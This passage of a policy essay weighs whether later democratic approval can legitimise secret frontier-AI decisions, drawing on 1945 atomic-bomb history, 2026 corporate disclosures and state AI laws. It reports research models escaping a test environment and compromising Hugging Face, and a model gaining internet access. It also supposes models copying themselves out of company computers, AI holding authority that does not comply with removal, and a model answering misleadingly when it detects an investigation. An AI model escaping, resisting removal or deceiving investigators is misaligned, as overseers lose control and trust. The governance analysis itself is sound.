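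This arrangement lacks one of the few pressures toward disclosure that existed in 1944. The War Department briefed seven legislators because it needed more money than it could take from existing accounts. Private companies can raise money without telling Congress what it is for, so a legislator who wants to know what a company is doing in secret has no appropriation to hold up. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

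### Secrecy in December 2026

OpenAI trains research models that it has not released, and outsiders have learned about some of them because something went wrong. In July 2026, according to Axios, it announced that models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. A research model then gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it recounted in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

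OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing these episodes. But it alone decided when training was safe enough to resume, and training had already resumed by the time the November account appeared, so readers could judge the decision but had no part in making it.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions was low. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October and guessed that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But examples missing from the public version of the report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A citizen who approved of Anthropic's safeguards based on the published report would have lacked material facts. Unlike the public of 1945, though, that citizen could learn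 from METR's review that the hidden evidence was less favorable.

Another secret of 2026 concerned encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." The findings stayed secret for months, according to VandeHei, until the NSA issued a public warning on 2 December.

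Meanwhile the agency had asked the companies to stop this research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all stopped. VandeHei is less certain that they all complied, and the joint statement mentions no pause. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first. One source feared that the restrictions might bar foreign cryptographers from reading their own work. The "born secret" rule of 1946 was similarly sweeping, but Congress had voted for it. Reuters could not determine whether the new proposals would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

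Most of this secrecy is defensible under the rule that disclosure may wait only while it would itself cause the harm. If the companies published a way to break common encryption before banks could replace it, they would be helping thieves. Withholding their "exact discovery timelines" is harder to defend. The dates might reveal a little about how difficult the search was, but the public needs them to judge whether officials waited too long to issue a warning.

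Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when." He may be right about code-breaking. But all the officials in these accounts belong to the executive branch, and nothing in them suggests that Congress took part.

### What state laws require

Three states require large AI developers to disclose some of what they do. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the developers' main duties.

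- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.
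- Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties from the start of 2027. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, the first state law to do so.

These laws apply mostly when a company releases a model or has an accident. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own use and has no reportable incident apparently doesn't have to tell the public that the model exists. California requires companies to summarize the catastrophic risks of internal use, but the summaries go to the state's emergency office and stay confidential. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with California's law, covers models deployed externally, but covers those deployed internally only "in some cases." A $1 million fine would hardly deter a company worth $1 trillion.

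Legislators have proposed going further. According to Hashim and colleagues, California announced plans in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan updated her FRONTIER Act to cover the catastrophic risks of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a more capable successor.

### Six decisions, five tests

Whether later approval of a secret decision would count depends on what officials or executives decided. The table applies the five tests to six decisions, assuming that legislators first hear of each one some months later. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

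| Secret decision | Would judges know the material facts? | Could they approve this act in particular? | Would they have a real choice? | Could refusal have consequences? | Could those harmed, and the judges, speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Yes, if test results survive | Yes | Yes, unless someone has copied it | Yes, the company could lose the model | Yes |
| Using it to automate AI research | Doubtful, if nobody followed the work | Only as a whole, not step by step | Partly; research can stop, but methods remain known | Yes, while people can still shut it down | Yes, at first |
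| Giving it to the military | Only members with access to secrets | Yes, if the bill names it | Yes, until the forces depend on it | Yes, Congress could cut funds | Americans could; foreign victims might not |
| Releasing its weights | Mostly; anyone can test it | Yes | No, since nobody can recall the copies | Yes, for the company | Yes, except those killed by misuse |
| Giving AI systems lasting authority | Doubtful, if the systems control the records | Yes, on paper | Only if people can still remove them | Only if the systems comply | Uncertain |
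| Using AI to disable a rival | Slowly, and in part | Yes | No, if people died or the rival struck back | Yes, though success would protect officials | Not the dead, and the rival's people have no vote |

A legislature could reverse the first decision most easily, by ordering the company to delete the model or lock it away. The company's loss would be huge but reversible. It would lose the cost of training, which Chessen and Martell thought might reach $100 billion by 2027, and perhaps its lead over competitors.

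However, experts disagree about whether a secret model would stay in one place. Aschenbrenner expects China to steal models from private companies, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found companies may be unable to stop determined governments without help. She also warns that a sufficiently powerful model could copy itself out of the company's computers before training finished. If either happened, deleting the original would achieve little.

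Automated research is harder to reverse because each model helps to build the next. Suppose a company has built three generations of models by the time Congress hears about it. Congress could require the company to return to the first and give up everything built since, but researchers would still know which methods had worked. If the first model had a hidden flaw, its successors might share it. According to Hashim and colleagues, some people think AI could build its own successors by the summer of 2027, while others expect this later. How many generations a legislature might miss depends largely on when this happens.

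Whether Congress could take a model back from the military depends on what kind of technology AGI turns out to be. Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. If he is right, withdrawing it after the armed forces had rebuilt themselves around it could leave the country almost defenseless. Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology and reject the idea of a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence decides a conflict. In that case, Congress might be able to end one military use of AGI and keep the others, which would weaken the country's defenses much less. Experience might settle this dispute, but by then the military might already depend on AGI.

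Releasing the weights would let researchers everywhere examine the model, which would give the public the best evidence for judging the decision. It would also leave the public the least choice, because no law could retrieve the copies. Experts disagree about how much harm this would do. Aschenbrenner fears that releasing the most advanced models would arm China and terrorists, but sees a useful role for released models a couple of years behind. A government could reduce the harm of a bad release by strengthening its defenses, but that might cost far more than the release saved.

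A government could give AI systems lasting authority by letting them run an agency or command weapons in a way that makes them hard to replace. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes how officials might gradually hand over decisions that now depend on human judgment. Congress could revoke the authority by law. The revocation would be easy to carry out if the systems obeyed it, but might not work at all otherwise.

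Experts do not know how hard it is to make AI obey reliably. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that the problem could be anything from very easy to impossible. Before granting AI systems the authority, a legislature should therefore ask for evidence that people can still remove them, because a failed attempt at removal would be a very dangerous way to learn that they can't.

Using AI to disable a rival most resembles the bombing of Hiroshima. A cyberattack that shut down a rival's computing centers might be partly reversible, because the rival could rebuild them, but any deaths from hospitals losing power or from a retaliatory missile strike would not be. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that officials plan a nonviolent way to use any decisive advantage while leaving adversaries their sovereignty, but she admits this may be impossible. If the government meant to hide its role, the covert-action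 statute would generally require a presidential finding before the attack. The statute exempts traditional military activities, however, so whether the requirement applied would depend largely on how government lawyers classified the attack.

### AI that influences its own judges

In August 1945, officials used press releases to shape what Americans thought of the bomb, but newspapers were already contradicting the official description of Hiroshima as a military base. An AI company or government could have much more influence if people asked its AI systems to explain the decision they were judging. The systems could answer millions of people individually, and few users could compare their answers.

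Kokotajlo expects this temptation to arise inside the companies. A communications team would want AGI's help against the company's critics. Leaders might also find that their latest model kept reaching a politically inconvenient conclusion, and would have to decide whether to retrain it until it stopped. If they did, citizens would not know that anything was missing and so could not ask about it, as they could with a visibly censored page.

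Approval obtained this way would fail Rosemary Carter's condition that an act must not manufacture the consent that is supposed to justify it. But using an AI system does not by itself make a person's approval worthless. A system could help a citizen find the crucial memorandum among a million pages, which would have helped readers of Stimson's article greatly in 1947. The approval is suspect when the people seeking it control the only systems available, or when nobody independent can check what those systems leave out.

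The strength of the influence is hard to predict. People may distrust a chatbot that praises its maker, and competing companies have a reason to expose one another. In the encryption case, however, competing companies cooperated with each other and with the government on what to disclose, though they had a good reason to.

### Preventing a verdict

The officials who built the atomic bomb could not use it to stop Congress from judging them. They depended on a large workforce, on appropriations and on soldiers who would have refused to arrest legislators. AI could replace many of the people whose cooperation a government needs. Bostrom warns that widespread automation of policing, propaganda and military capabilities could lend itself to coups. Aschenbrenner thinks that if private companies developed superintelligence, individual chief executives might be able to overthrow the government without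 their employees' help, because AI would be doing most of the work.

Gross wanted officials to fear that the public might not forgive them, but powerful AI could make that fear dangerous. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who have taken reckless risks with AI, worry that they will stand trial if they give up power, and ask their AI systems how to avoid a trial. In 1945 the fear of an inquiry gave officials a motive to make the bomb succeed, but officials with powerful enough AI could respond to the same fear by using the AI to prevent the inquiry.

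Aschenbrenner answers worries about government power by pointing out that the American military could already seize control of the country. Laws, courts and elections have restrained it for centuries, and he trusts them more than AI companies' new governance schemes. The record partly supports him, but one of the restraints he lists is that generals refuse illegal orders. An AI system will refuse such orders only if its developers have built it to, and they may have decided in secret whose orders it should follow.

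Bullock and colleagues also describe the danger of a state that is too weak. They use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies survive in a narrow corridor between a state that controls everything and one too weak to govern. If private groups gained AGI and the state did not, a legislature might be free to condemn a secret decision but unable to enforce its verdict.

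### Keeping later approval meaningful

Congress could set legal limits on secret AI work in advance. This is much easier than it would have been in 1943, because members can debate general rules in public without revealing how any model works. For example, they could forbid companies from giving AI systems control of nuclear weapons without knowing which company was closest to building AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project have a board of technical experts, authorized by Congress to approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of what those models may do.

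Such a board would be better than the briefings of 1944, because Congress as a whole would have created it and it could refuse approval. Dahl's objection to guardians would still apply, because technical experts have no special skill in weighing other people's lives. The board would also need clear limits to enforce. Hastings-Woodhouse finds that AI companies' frameworks often define danger thresholds vaguely, and Congress might define its limits just as vaguely.

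Congress could give secret programs expiry dates, so that they lapse unless it renews them. The legal basis for collecting phone records in bulk lapsed this way in 2015. Expiry dates work for training, research and military use, which can still be stopped, but they are useless once a model's weights are public. Renewals would also have to be frequent, because a program could go through many generations of models in four years. The law should make the safer outcome the default at expiry. For example, monitoring of a program's models should continue even if the program lapses.

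Investigators would need preserved records of the test results, the instructions that developers gave the systems, and the internal objections. Objections are especially easy to hide, as the Army did with Szilard's petition. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel for dissent in which a representative argues an employee's case anonymously and someone has to resolve it.

AI also makes a new kind of record possible. If a model advised on a decision, investigators could later question a preserved copy of it, which they cannot do with the Interim Committee as it was in 1945. The model might give misleading answers if it could tell it was being investigated, and spies might steal the copy, but it would still be valuable evidence. Someone other than the developer should hold the copy, because a developer who expects blame has a motive to get rid of it.

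Voters cannot punish the officials responsible for a decision if the records stay secret for half a century, as many American nuclear documents have. A law could set the disclosure date beforehand, so that officials could not extend the secrecy by declaring that the crisis continues. Events could also trigger disclosure. Kokotajlo would require companies to start publishing their internal results once a model reached an agreed score. Hastings-Woodhouse would have technical staff report to a project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a listed capability appeared. Congress could use similar triggers for reports to itself.

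The encryption findings suggest how staged disclosure might work. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to safer encryption in the first half of 2027. A law could require them to publish their timelines then, and to publish their methods only once most hospitals, banks and governments had also switched.

A rule against taking any irreversible step before a vote would do the most to protect a later judgment, because the people judging would still have a choice to make. It would cover releasing the most dangerous model weights, granting lasting authority and attacking a rival. Congress could vote in a closed session, which both houses have held before. Members would still be authorizing the step in advance, although voters would learn of it only later. A secret shared with 535 legislators may leak, but they could decide whether to take the step without being given the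 weights or the methods.

The main weakness of this rule is that people may not recognize an irreversible step until they have taken it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a model's new abilities can surprise even its developers, and that some dangers could arise during training. A company might take such a step during routine work by giving a model wider access to the company's computers. Congress could require a safety review before any such expansion, but it would then have to accept many delays that turned out to be unnecessary.

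### If a rival will not wait

Supporters of speed object that a rival will not pause while Congress debates. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a military conflict. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made a similar point about the NSA's restrictions. He told Reuters that foreign companies would do the forbidden research and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A source in Geo News said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind.

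If those figures are right and each day of delay shortens the lead by a day, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. Ten days for a closed debate and a vote would take one-ninth. A law passed in advance would cause no delay at the moment of decision, unless it required officials to stop. The government accepted delay to protect secrecy when it asked American companies to halt this research, so it can hardly argue that any delay to obtain consent is unthinkable.

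Secrecy may not preserve the lead. Kokotajlo observes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Publishing a model's test scores or the argument for its safety would give China little that its spies could not find out, and would not help it build the same model. The case for publishing is weaker for technical methods, which could save a rival months of work, and most critics of secrecy would let companies protect those.

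The objection is strongest when a rival is about to do something irreversible itself. If an attack by an AI system were already shutting down power stations, officials could not wait ten days to respond. A law could let them take defensive steps immediately and require a vote within days for those steps to continue. Extending this exception to rivals who might attack next year would be much riskier, because there would nearly always be a rival who fit that description.

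Most cases would then depend on officials' estimate of the harm from waiting, which can go out of date. Work on the atomic bomb continued even after American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. A law on AI could require officials who cite a rival's progress to record their evidence at the time and update the record when the intelligence changes. An outside body could hold the record so that officials could not rewrite it after learning how the race turned out.
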